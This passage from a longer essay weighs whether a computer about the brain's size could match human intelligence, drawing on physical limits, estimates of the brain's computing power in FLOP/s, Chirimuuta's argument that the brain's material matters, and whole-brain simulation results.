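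We therefore cannot use the limit to determine whether a computer of the brain's mass could match the brain. A 1.4-kilogram brick has the same limit as a living brain, and so does the brain of someone who died an hour ago. Lloyd writes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all physical systems register information "merely by existing". A brick's atoms constantly jostle one another, and one can count each collision as an operation, but those operations don't perform useful tasks such as calculating someone's taxes.

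Later work has moved the limit in both directions. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds a thousand to a billion times lower than Lloyd's, and gets only 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a computer that stores its bits in atomic nuclei. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, argues that energy alone sets no limit. He describes a quantum system that runs through a sequence of logic gates in about the minimum time for flipping one bit. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the gates still act in the right order. A firm limit needs further assumptions, such as how densely bits can be packed. Even the lowest of these figures is far above anything that exists, so the dispute does not affect the size claim. Landauer's limit, on the energy needed to erase a bit, concerns power rather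 than mass.

Reilly and Lloyd put the brain's energy advantage over current AI at a factor of about 10⁵. They attribute the gap to the architecture of digital machines, since physics would allow far more efficient ones. The figure compares the power used to train a large language model with the 20 watts of a working brain. The comparison is rough because developers train a model once and can then run many copies of it. But if the gap does come from architecture, its current size doesn't show how small it could become.

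### If the brain is a classical machine

Defenders of the size claim have a good reply to the argument from Feynman's rule. The exponential growth applies to simulating quantum systems, and although the brain's atoms obey quantum mechanics, the brain probably does not use quantum effects to think. If it doesn't, a classical computer would avoid the exponential growth, and its overhead might be a modest factor.

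The main calculation supporting this is in Max Tegmark's *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). A quantum computer relies on superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once. Superpositions are fragile. When a stray molecule bounces off an object that is in two places at once, it carries away information about where the object is, and the superposition is lost for practical purposes. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark calculated how long decoherence takes in a neuron and compared that with how long the neuron takes to fire.

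When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions rush in through the membrane of its axon, the long fibre that carries its signal. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides of the membrane at once. A collision with any one of them would destroy the superposition. At body temperature each ion is hit roughly 10¹⁴ times a second, so a million ions are hit about 10²⁰ times a second and the superposition lasts about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Firing takes between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a second, which is at least 10¹⁶ times longer. Tegmark's estimates are rough, but even an imaginary neuron that used a single ion would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

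Tegmark calculated that quantum superpositions in microtubules, where Penrose looks for quantum effects, would last 10⁻¹³ seconds. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that he had analysed a model nobody held. He had assumed that parts of the microtubule would be in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In the theory that Stuart Hameroff developed with Penrose, the two places are only about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, some ten million times less. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that shielding by ordered water around the microtubules could extend this to as long as a tenth of a second.

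This dispute does not affect the result for neurons, because Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of firing and not firing are unlikely. Their corrected figure also gives Penrose little support. According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), quantum effects would have to last at least until a neuron has fired for his idea to be plausible. A time of 10⁻⁴ seconds is barely long enough for the fastest firing, and the longer times depend on the shielding. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber conclude that decoherence rules out the Hameroff-Penrose model, but they think Tegmark goes too far in rejecting every quantum account of the brain.

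Tegmark has a more general argument for going that far. Even if some part of the brain kept its quantum states for a long time, it would have to influence neurons to affect what a person says or does. As soon as it did, the neurons' constant collisions would destroy its superpositions too. This argument doesn't exclude a quantum process that finishes before it passes on an ordinary result. Reilly and Lloyd mention that plants use quantum effects in photosynthesis, so warm living tissue can use them. But nobody has found a process in the brain that does a quantum computation and passes the result to neurons.

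If the brain is a noisy classical system, Feynman's random method can simulate it. The simulator can follow one possible history, adding random noise of the right strength and updating each small region from its neighbours, instead of tracking an amplitude for every joint state of the brain's particles. Some of the chemistry inside a neuron depends on quantum mechanics, but a modeller can measure the reaction rates and put them into the simulation. The computation required then grows in proportion to the amount of tissue and the length of time simulated.

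### Why R has to be measured

Proportional growth is much better than exponential growth, but it doesn't determine how large the machine must be. Suppose a simulator needs 1,000 chips for every cubic millimetre of brain. It obeys Feynman's rule, since twice as much tissue takes twice as many chips. But a brain has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so the machine would need 1.3 billion chips. If one chip could simulate 1,000 cubic millimetres, 1,300 chips would be enough, and they would fit in a large room. The physics that makes the brain classical is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the number of chips either.

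The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, whereas transistors can switch around a billion times a second, so one circuit could do the work of many neurons in turn. But a neuron is a living cell full of chemical reactions. If its contribution to thought depends on many of them, a chip may need a lot of circuitry to replace one cell.

The size claim is therefore an empirical question. The answer depends on how much of a neuron's activity matters for what a person can do, and how much hardware it takes to get the same effect. Neither follows from the fact that neurons are ordinary matter. The answer also changes as engineers improve their chips, and it could change suddenly if someone found a better program, as the chess machines show. The belief that R will one day fall to 1 may well be right, but it is a forecast about technology.

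The brain proves that about 1.4 kilograms of living tissue, organised as a brain, is enough for human intelligence, but not that nothing smaller would be enough. Evolution had to work with cells, which have their own limits. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres would be too noisy to be useful. The ion channels in its membrane sometimes open by chance, and in such a thin fibre a single opening can trigger a false signal. Scientific American points out that engineers can start again with new components, whereas evolution has had to keep modifying parts that are half a billion years old. A machine built from other parts might need less space than a brain, so R could be well below 1.

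### The reverse error

The opposite mistake is to conclude that no machine could match a brain with resources that people could have, because detailed simulations of neural tissue take enormous amounts of computation. The conclusion needs another premise, that simulating the brain is the least resource-intensive way to match it. Landgrebe and Smith state a premise of this kind when they claim that there is no other way to engineer human-level intelligence, but most people who make the mistake leave it out.

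A pocket calculator shows what is wrong with the inference. Its chip contains far more than 300 electrons, so by Feynman's count no classical computer could store the amplitudes for an exact simulation of it. But a calculator of a different make can match it and costs a few pounds. The second calculator only has to give the same answers, so it can leave out almost everything the electrons in the first one are doing. We don't know how much a machine could leave out and still match a brain, but we can't assume that matching one takes as much computation as simulating it exactly.

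The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta comes close to this inference in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), but she limits her conclusion to human-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). She argues that brains save energy by using the particular chemistry of living cells, and that digital hardware could not feasibly reproduce all of it. She therefore concludes that "human-like AGI running on digital hardware is not feasible". She uses "human-like AGI" to mean a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms.

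That definition excludes a machine that reaches the same results by a different route. Chirimuuta says her argument does not rule out artificial neural networks with an "alien form of information processing" that people may wish to call intelligence. A reader who drops "human-like" from her conclusion makes the reverse error. She also leaves open how much energy it would take to simulate a neural circuit's chemistry. She asks for estimates, which would show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or a demand too large for any technology to meet.

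## The case from estimates of the brain's computing power

To support the size claim with measurements, its defenders need to estimate how much computing the brain's work takes and compare that with how much a machine can do per kilogram and per watt. Most estimates are in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

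Carlsmith reviewed these estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He wanted a number of FLOP/s, not necessarily the smallest, that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right program. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one, but a cleverer builder might need far fewer.

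### From the retina to the whole brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec started from a part of the nervous system whose job he thought computers could already do. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges and movement in one small patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and people can distinguish about ten separate images a second. For the whole retina this gives

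1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 10⁹ calculations a second.

By Moravec's figures the brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000 and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the brain.

Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method and finds problems with both of its steps. Besides the work Moravec allowed for, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals in individual fibres. One of these networks would need about 22 billion FLOP/s for 2,500 fibres, or roughly 10⁷ per fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000. But Carlsmith suspects that such networks do much more arithmetic than the task requires.

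The second step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, depends on whether one scales by neurons or synapses. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Across this full range of scaling factors, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain, and the figures from the newer networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

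Carlsmith also tried the method on the visual cortex, using a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. Running it ten times a second takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he assumed that fully human performance would take 100 times more computation, and that this kind of sorting uses 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's. Scaling up gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He compares the second assumption to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces, and admits that he more or less made up both.

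### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's parts. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels along its axon to the synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Processes inside a cell can affect a person's behaviour only if they change the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

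The calculation multiplies three numbers. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Each spike costs 1 to 100 operations. One operation is enough to add the synapse's effect to the receiving neuron's voltage, and the higher figure allows for complications such as the exact timing of the effect. The lowest and highest results are

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 operation = 10¹³ FLOP/s

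10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 operations = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Some older estimates assumed an average of 100 spikes a second, which would make both results at least 100 times higher. The brain's energy supply makes such a high average unlikely. Carlsmith cites Peter Lennie's calculation that neurons in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does if they averaged even 1.8 spikes a second.

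The range also has to cover the computation that determines when each neuron fires. Carlsmith's (2020) summary of the longer study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons, that again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning adds an uncertain amount, though the standard way of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them. The brain also has slower and less precise kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift through the tissue. Carlsmith's best guess is that these matter but would add little to the total.

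The AI researcher Jacob Cannell reached a similar figure in a later essay, *Brain Efficiency*. He assumes that each synapse is active about once every two seconds and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is weak confirmation, because both men count spikes at synapses. As Carlsmith says of the many earlier estimates of this kind, none is a good guide if the basic approach is wrong.

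Taking all his methods together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

### The estimates beside an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Carlsmith's example was Nvidia's V100, which performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 300 watts. The plug-in card version of the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, performs about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 350 watts, using 16-bit numbers. It weighs about 1.2 kilograms, a little less than a brain. The later B200 is about three times as fast but uses about three times the power.

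The table shows how many H100 cards would supply different numbers of FLOP/s. R is the mass of the cards divided by that of a 1.4-kilogram brain.

| FLOP/s needed | H100 cards | Mass | Power | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | about 1/75 of one | 16 g | 5 W | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.3 | 1.6 kg | 470 W | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁷ | 130 | 160 kg | 47 kW | 110 |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 million | 1,600 tonnes | 470 MW | 1.1 million |

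If 10¹⁵ is right, a machine of about the brain's mass can already do enough arithmetic, though it uses over 20 times the brain's power. This is the best evidence for the size claim so far. But 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ are also plausible, so R could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 110. The table also makes the cards look better than they would in practice, because it assumes they always run at full speed and leaves out the computer that houses them and its cooling.

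The table also shows why some common comparisons of power are misleading. Chirimuuta quotes Jamadar and colleagues as saying that a large computing cluster uses "up to six orders of magnitude" more power than the brain, based on 2 megawatts for the cluster and 17 watts for the brain. The ratio of those figures is about 118,000, or about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Even the corrected figure is little guide to efficiency, because the cluster and the brain are not doing the same work. At the H100's efficiency, matching the brain's number of operations would take about a quarter of the brain's 20 watts if the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, and about 2,300 times the brain's 20 watts if it performs 10¹⁷.

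### What physics allows on 20 watts

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, known as Landauer's limit. Erasing a bit means putting a memory cell into a known state, such as 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the computer has to give off heat to its surroundings. The minimum is

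E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 20-watt device can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives back 8, so it erases at least 8. At that rate, 20 watts would allow about 9 × 10²⁰ operations a second, almost a million times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵. Existing designs for multiplying circuits erase more bits, but even the most efficient one that Carlsmith cites, which erases 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, would allow about 10¹⁹ multiplications a second. Landauer's limit therefore permits, by a wide margin, a 20-watt computer that does as much as a brain. Real chips are far less efficient than the limit allows. A V100 uses about a billion times as much energy per operation as the minimum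 needed to erase one bit.

Carlsmith also uses the limit to estimate the most computation the brain could be doing. This works only if each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP is enough to reproduce that step. Neither assumption is certain. The first could fail because a computer can, in principle, erase almost nothing as it works, which is called reversible computing. For example, if it adds 58 and 23 and keeps the 58 along with the total of 81, it can subtract to recover the 23 and so undo the addition.

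Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain works this way, because it is warm and noisy and relies on diffusion, which cannot be run backwards. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its fuel, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules a second, so it would be limited to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This limit depends more on Christiano's judgement about biology than on Landauer's limit.

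### Is the brain close to the limits?

Cannell thinks that conventional computers mostly can't reach the efficiency that Landauer's limit allows. The minimum applies only to a switch that works infinitely slowly or gives the wrong result half the time. A fast and reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times the minimum. Cannell estimates that sending a reliable signal along a wire takes about another electronvolt per nanometre, which fits measurements of the wires in real chips. On this basis, he calculates that signals along the brain's axons and dendrites need at least about 1 watt.

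Cannell then adds the energy used by the synapses. To multiply with 8-bit precision, an analogue device such as a synapse has to move about 100,000 charged particles, at roughly a tenth of an electronvolt each. For the whole brain this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts and concludes that, given its size, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit. He believes that graphics chips from 2021 are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own physical limit.

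Other figures seem to contradict this because they leave out the length of axon a spike travels along. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT and amounts to sending a single bit, which puts it billions of times above Landauer's limit for one bit. But Cannell counts a minimum energy for every nanometre of axon. At 1 electronvolt per nanometre, a spike along an axon whose branches total 10 centimetres (10⁸ nanometres) would need about 4 × 10⁹ times kT. A spike can therefore be fairly close to the limit for sending a bit along that much axon.

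Critics reply that Cannell's limit applies only to machines with ordinary wires and the brain's layout. Other machines could send signals as light, use superconducting wires, compute reversibly or pack their parts closer together. Cannell argued that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin (900 degrees Celsius). The critics pointed out that his formula describes an object that cools only by radiating heat, whereas blood cools brains, and air or liquid cools chips. Cannell answered that fluid passing through a smaller object can also carry away less heat. He accepts that reversible computers might go well beyond his limit but thinks they are far from practical.

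Both sides can therefore agree that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limit, but they disagree about how soon engineers could do much better. The size claim can still be true even if Cannell is right that the brain is near the practical limit. A conventional machine could then hardly use less power for the same work, but it wouldn't necessarily need more. Today's chips would have to get considerably more efficient to match the brain on 20 watts, mostly by moving less data.

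### Memory and moving data

A machine that copies the brain's method must store the strength of each synapse. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses need 100 terabytes. An H100 card has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing them all would take 1,250 cards, which together weigh 1.5 tonnes and use about 440 kilowatts. By Carlsmith's best guess, one or two cards could do the arithmetic. The memory requirement therefore raises R from about 1 to about 1,000.

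Cannell noticed the same mismatch in the chips of 2021. A single chip could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory the network needs. He adds that a thousand chips, enough to hold the network, could run a thousand copies of it at once. The memory per copy is modest if all the copies keep the same connections. But this doesn't support the size claim, which requires a small machine that can work alone.

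Cheap storage is light enough but too slow. A hundred one-terabyte memory cards would hold all the synapse strengths and weigh about 25 grams, but reading them all once, at 100 megabytes a second each, would take almost three hours. The brain avoids this problem because each synapse stores its own strength and uses it on the spot. In a conventional machine, the data has to travel from the memory to the processor. Cannell calculates that moving 10¹⁵ bits over 3 centimetres takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, not counting the arithmetic.

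Carlsmith's communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. Christiano estimated that the brain sends about 10¹¹ bytes a second over short distances and 10⁹ over long ones. A V100 GPU moves about 10¹² bytes a second on the chip and 3 × 10¹¹ to other devices. If brains and chips have a similar balance between communication and arithmetic, the brain does no more than a V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts compared the brain with eight supercomputers instead, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate, and the balance may well not be similar, because the brain stores and processes information in the same place.

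Chips that combine memory and arithmetic, as synapses do, could avoid much of the energy used to move data. Cannell expects that such a machine, with as many synapses as the brain and running at the brain's speed, would also use about 10 watts. If so, the size claim would also hold in a different material, but nobody has built such a machine.

### Speed and room to grow

Electronic circuits switch about a million times faster than neurons fire, and they also carry signals more than a million times faster. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a wire travel at roughly half the speed of light. At these speeds, a spike takes about a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres across the brain, and in that time an electronic signal could cross a 30-metre hall several thousand times.

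This speed takes energy. Cannell estimates that an electronic equivalent of the brain, with all its synapses working at once, would use about 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster than the brain, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. The brain may be slow because running slowly lets it use a very large memory with less energy.

A machine can also be scaled up in ways that a brain cannot. Carlsmith notes that evolution had to produce a brain that fits in a skull, runs on what the body can supply, grows from the instructions in a genome and repairs itself. Engineers can add more chips and connect them to a power station, which makes it much more likely that people could build a machine to match the brain. But a machine that fills a hall and uses megawatts would support only the digital claim.

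### What an operation count leaves out

FLOP/s measure only how much arithmetic a machine can do per second. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had a program that would make it as capable as a person. Creating such a program can take far more computing than running it, so a machine could be large enough to run a program that no one yet has the computing power to train. An image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

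The estimates also depend on which details of the brain a model has to include. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons, and 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith's range assumes that a fairly simple account of spikes and synapses is enough. If single neurons do much more complicated work than this account describes, the true figure could be well above 10¹⁷.

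The true figure could also be well below 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith shows how by applying the mechanistic method to a V100 chip, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs through about 10⁹ cycles a second. Allowing one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way, because the brain may use many unreliable neurons to do what one reliable circuit could do.

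Carlsmith thinks the arguments for a lower figure are stronger, but he points out that it is easier to show that a number is enough than that it is necessary. Researchers could find out which details matter by modeling a whole nervous system and removing details one at a time. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had used it to build a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions.

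## The case that the brain's material matters in practice

Estimates in FLOP/s depend on the assumption that someone could describe the brain's work as arithmetic and run it on another machine. Chirimuuta doubts that any such description would be both complete and feasible to run. She calls a system practically medium dependent if nobody could feasibly reproduce everything it does in a fundamentally different material. She appeals to nothing beyond ordinary chemistry and asks what people could actually build, so her argument is compatible with the possibility claim and even with the digital claim, which sets no limit on resources.

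### Two conditions

For Chirimuuta, a system is practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system, such as a program or a set of equations, can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for every capacity that researchers have observed in the system.

By her definition, metal is a fundamentally different material from both living cells and carbon-based plastic. She excludes speculative technology when judging what is feasible. She considers only the brain's cognitive capacities, so a machine would not have to repair cell membranes.

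Some old analogue calculators, which computed integrals with a spinning metal disc, meet both conditions because a rigid plastic disc would work as well. She thinks ordinary digital computers also meet them, although building one from a different class of chemicals might be very hard. Quantum computers probably don't meet them, because no classical machine could match their speed. Practical medium dependence is therefore not unique to living things.

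Descriptions of the brain seem to meet one condition at the expense of the other. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they only roughly model the brain's electrical signals and leave out its chemistry. Chemical processes control how synapses change, for example, and artificial networks learn at very different rates from animals. A description of every molecule might capture all of this, but it would take too much computation to run. The dispute is about whether some description in between would meet both conditions. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists have not settled this, but she thinks evolution gives a reason to think none would.

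### Why using the material is cheaper

She explains the idea with a person who signals by moving a forearm. An arm that can only be up or down sends one bit, but if the person watching can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm sends four bits, which would otherwise take four arms. The richer code is easier to misread, since a tired arm that droops slightly sends a different message. It also depends on how arms move, so it would not work with a lamp that is either on or off.

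Chirimuuta relies on a 1998 comparison by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar for the energy and components that real circuits need. An analogue circuit represents a number by a physical quantity such as a current. It can add two currents by joining two wires, whereas a digital circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers needs more than 200 transistors. Sarpeshkar found that analogue computing can use far less energy and far fewer components, but noise limits its precision. Doubling the precision of a digital number takes one more bit, while doubling the precision of an analogue signal requires halving the noise, which typically takes about four times the energy. Digital circuits are therefore worth the extra components when a task needs high precision.

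Chirimuuta compares the brain to an analogue computer, without claiming that it is one, to argue that a system gets more out of its material by using more of that material's properties. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and run, and food was limited, so evolution favoured getting as much signalling as possible from the energy available. Cells could signal with little extra energy by reusing chemical reactions that already served other purposes. She cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local reactions that use little energy. Neurons use spikes, which take more energy, for signals that must travel far and arrive at a precise time.

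A system that could work equally well in any material has to ignore most properties of the one it has and keep them from interfering. A laptop, for instance, uses energy to run a fan partly so that heat does not turn a 0 into a 1. Chirimuuta argues that evolution could not have sustained this kind of waste. If she is right, the brain uses many of its physical properties at once, and any model complete enough to capture them would take too many resources to run in another material. She concludes that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware and that the only feasible way to build it is with engineered living cells. Most neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, face the same problem because they copy only their electrical activity.

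### Other arguments from the material

Michael Conrad, whose 1989 paper inspired part of Chirimuuta's argument, compared programmable computers with living things. A programmable computer must keep its hardware fixed while its software changes, or its owner would have to rebuild it for every new task. In living things, structure and function change together. Conrad concluded that a programmable machine could replace the brain only if this flexibility made no difference to adaptive behaviour, which he thought unreasonable to expect. But software can represent changing structure by adding or deleting connections in a simulated network while the chip stays the same, though this takes extra computation.

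Rosa Cao's 2022 argument depends on what neurons detect. Each neuron has a range of chemical sensors and interacts with glial cells, which neuroscientists tend to overlook because they are not electrically excitable. Cao sees no efficient way to reproduce all these interactions except with the original chemistry. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) add the premise that spikes and continuous chemical processes shape each other at every scale in the brain. They argue that nobody can therefore cleanly separate an algorithm from the tissue that carries it out, though their main concern is consciousness.

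Paul Thagard (2022) argues that even if thinking is computation, and so independent of its material in theory, doing the same computation without neurons may take too much energy to be practical. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, proposes a general rule that simulating a complex system takes more energy than the system itself uses. He estimates that simulating a roundworm's 302 neurons takes about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times what a real animal of that size uses. The rule fails for the weather. A hurricane releases heat at a rate of many trillions of watts, and a supercomputer can forecast its path on a few million. The forecast takes less energy because it leaves out almost everything the air molecules do. Winfield says the energy needed depends on how faithful the simulation is, so his rule could still hold for brains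 if a useful simulation has to be very detailed.

Geoffrey Hinton agrees that using the hardware's own properties saves energy, but he draws a different conclusion. In 2022 he described "mortal computation", in which a network learns on cheap, low-power analogue circuits that all differ slightly, and adapts to the quirks of its own. Nobody could copy what it had learned to another device, so its knowledge would be lost when the device broke. A person's knowledge is similarly tied to one brain. By 2023 Hinton had come to think that digital systems might be the better form of intelligence because, although they use more energy, thousands of identical copies can each learn something different and pool it by exchanging connection strengths, which brains cannot do.

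The philosopher Zoe Drayson (2025) defends medium independence against arguments from neurochemistry. She grants that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how a brain processes information. But she argues that computing means carrying out a formal system, a set of symbols and rules like those of chess, and that such rules do not depend on any particular material. A bishop moves diagonally whether it is made of wood or appears on a screen. Chirimuuta replies that nobody has shown that the brain carries out a formal system. Engineers designed computers to do so, whereas neuroscientists derive their equations by leaving out details of living tissue. She adds that even if Drayson is right, a silicon version of the brain might need "a data centre the size of Asia". This second reply is stronger, because Drayson's account of computation leaves open how much hardware a silicon brain would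 need, which depends on how much of the brain's detail it has to include.

### How much of a neuron matters

Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, describes an attempt to measure how complicated one neuron is. He and his supervisors, Idan Segev and Michael London, published the main result in 2021. They started with a detailed computer model of a large neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites and many of its ion channels. They simulated more than 200 hours of the neuron's response to random inputs, then trained artificial neural networks to predict from the same inputs whether the model would fire in each millisecond.

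They did the same for two simpler neurons. One was the layer 5 model without its NMDA receptors. These receptors let current in mainly when other inputs have already raised the voltage nearby, so the effect of one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. The other was an integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. In the table, accuracy is how often the network gives a higher score to a millisecond with a spike than to one without, so guessing would score 50 percent.

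| Neuron imitated | Smallest network reported | Input history used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 80 ms | 99.7% |
| Layer 5 without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 99.1% |
| Full layer 5 model | 5 to 8 layers (7 layers of 128 channels in the main example) | 153 ms in the main example | 99.1% in the main example |

A single kind of molecule therefore accounts for much of the neuron's complexity, which supports Chirimuuta's view that chemical details can matter. But the artificial network reproduces the receptors' effect on the neuron's spikes with ordinary arithmetic, and it runs several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. It is the kind of intermediate description she thinks unlikely, at least for one part of what a neuron does. This evidence is limited because the network imitated a computer model, not a living cell,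 and predicted only voltages and spikes, leaving out the slower chemistry by which a neuron learns.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduced a model that matched a detailed layer 5 neuron with a few thousand adjustable numbers, where the earlier type of network had needed millions. Suppose a machine uses each of these numbers once per millisecond and performs two operations each time. With 5 million numbers, one neuron takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ neurons take 10²¹. With 5,000 numbers per neuron, the total falls to 10¹⁸. Both totals are probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. Still, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range and would take about 1,300 H100 cards. Complicated neurons could therefore make the size claim false for today's chips, though a large company could still afford to run a full-sized network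 of them.

Comparisons between models of whole circuits also suggest that a model can leave out a lot of detail. Anton Arkhipov and colleagues (2018) modelled about 45,000 neurons from layer 4 of a mouse's visual cortex and tested the model with the kinds of images that experimenters show to mice. When they replaced the detailed neurons with extremely simple ones, the model still did satisfactorily on many measurements, although its numbers fitted the experiments less well. Chirimuuta herself cites this result as a sign that the question is open.

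Researchers have gone further with the fruit fly, because they have a wiring map of its whole brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model with more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses. They gave it the map and a prediction of which chemical messenger each neuron uses, but almost nothing else about the cells. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed some predictions by activating the same neurons in live flies. The model shows that wiring alone explains a good deal. But feeding and grooming are simple behaviours and the model does not learn, so it does not show that wiring is enough for everything a fly can do.

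### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran a much more detailed simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer. It modeled a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, dividing each neuron into many compartments and calculating the currents in each compartment. Using nearly all of Fugaku, the simulation took up to 32 seconds to reproduce one second of activity.

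A rough extrapolation to people is possible. The human neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses, or nearly 5,800 times as many as the simulated mouse cortex. To run in real time, the machine would also have to be 32 times faster. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of synapses, the simulation would need

5,800 × 32 ≈ 185,000 Fugakus.

Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, so the total would be about 5.5 trillion watts. The world's power stations together produce an average of about 3.5 trillion watts. The model also leaves out most of the chemical signalling that Cao describes.

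Chirimuuta is clearly right that the power needed for a simulation at this level of detail, on this type of computer, is out of reach. But the obstacle is far smaller than one that would require a computer the size of a planet. Machines and software 1,000 times more efficient would bring the power down to 5.5 billion watts, comparable to the output of a few large power stations. Chirimuuta would count on such an improvement only if there were good reason to expect it.

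### Whether chips can absorb the cost

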